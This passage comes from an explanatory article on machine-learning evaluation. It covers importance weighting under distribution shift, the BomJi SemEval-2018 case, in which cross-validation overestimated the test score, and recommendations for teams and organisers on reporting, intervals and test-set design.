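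If only 20 of the 1,000 items in the example were chat messages, each would get a weight of 35, and those 20 would account for 70% of the estimate. With no chat messages, there would be nothing to weight. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) reports the same limit in a related method that uses such weights to build prediction intervals. Under the most severe shifts in the study, the method could not give a finite interval for 85% of the points on average. Exact weights did no better than estimated ones, so the obstacle was a shortage of relevant held-out data.

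Weighting can't correct for concept shift either, because it still computes the losses from the old labels.

The method can work very well when its assumptions hold. Sugiyama and colleagues simulated 150 training points and a test set that lay mostly to one side of them, then fitted a straight line to a curved relationship. When they used ordinary cross-validation to choose how strongly to weight the training points, the average test error was 0.356. With the weighted version it was 0.077, close to the 0.069 they could have reached by using the test data to choose. The simulation had only one input variable, though, so the result may not carry over to text, which has thousands.

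### Choosing the training data: BomJi at SemEval-2018

A team can also respond to a shift by changing its training data. *BomJi at SemEval-2018 Task 10* (Santus, Biemann and Chersoni, 2018) describes a system for deciding whether an attribute distinguishes one word from another, as "wing" distinguishes a plane from a helicopter. The organisers released a training set of 17,782 examples and a validation set of 2,722. Five-fold cross-validation within either set gave very high scores, sometimes close to 0.95. When the team trained on one set and tested on the other, the score fell to about 0.60.

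The words to be compared in the validation set were about four times as frequent in ordinary text as those in the training set. The test words were more like those in the validation set, and the team trained its main submission on the validation set alone. It scored 0.73 and came second of 26. In a later comparison with the same features, training on the small validation set gave a test F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.66 for the much larger training set.

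The team chose its data well, but cross-validation still overestimated the result by about 0.2, partly because the same words recurred in many examples and the classifier could memorise them. Grouping the folds by word would have reduced the overestimate, though examples with three words are hard to group completely. The score from training on one set and testing on the other was a better guide. It gave an estimate of about 0.60 for a system trained on the training set, not far below the 0.66 that such a system got on the test.

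### What teams should report

"Ten-fold cross-validation" doesn't adequately describe how a score was estimated. *Model validation in machine learning* lists the phrase as a warning sign when a paper doesn't also name the unit that the folds kept together. Several other details would also help readers judge the score.

- **The number of configurations tried**, including those that someone tried by hand. With the spread of the scores, readers can estimate the selection optimism.
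- **The range of scores** across folds or sources. An average of 76.7% hides a centre at 61%.
- **Precision and recall**, for both cross-validation and the test, along with the prevalence. Readers can then work out how much of a fall in F1 came from the class balance.
- **The threshold rule**, meaning the value, the data used to tune it, and whether the submitted model produced the scores it was tuned on.

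The team should also save its fold assignments and out-of-fold predictions, since most of the diagnoses in the previous section require them. Writing down the expected test score, with a margin, before the official one arrives makes any explanation the team thinks of afterwards much easier to believe.

### What organisers can do

The most useful thing organisers can do is tell teams how the test set differs from the released data. Teams need to know whether the authors, sources, dates or annotators are new, and roughly how common each class is. If the exact prevalence would reveal too much, organisers can say whether it is close to that of the training data. They can also draw the development set from the same source as the test set. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation problems, suggests, among other safeguards, a separate set for tuning, so that teams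 don't overfit to the development set through repeated use.

Official scores should come with intervals, because a test set of a few hundred items is too small to support a ranking by the third decimal place. Organisers could also add one field to the submission form for each team's cross-validated score. This would create a systematic record of the gaps between cross-validated and official scores, which is now missing.

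Some organisers already follow parts of this advice. According to *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, the ASAP–Polaris–OpenADMET challenge on predicting the properties of possible drugs used blinded measurements from an active research programme and split them by time. Splitting by time matches how chemists would use such a model, on compounds nobody has made yet. *Mol-JEPA* (2026) reports results on the official splits of past OpenADMET challenges, which suggests that the organisers released the test data afterwards, as the LeWiDi-2025 organisers did with their labels.

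Releasing the test labels lets teams find out why their scores fell, but it also lets later researchers tune on the test set. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* notes that an audit of leading submissions to a public collection of drug-property benchmarks found leakage and reuse of the test data. Organisers who plan another round can release the old labels and collect a new test set.
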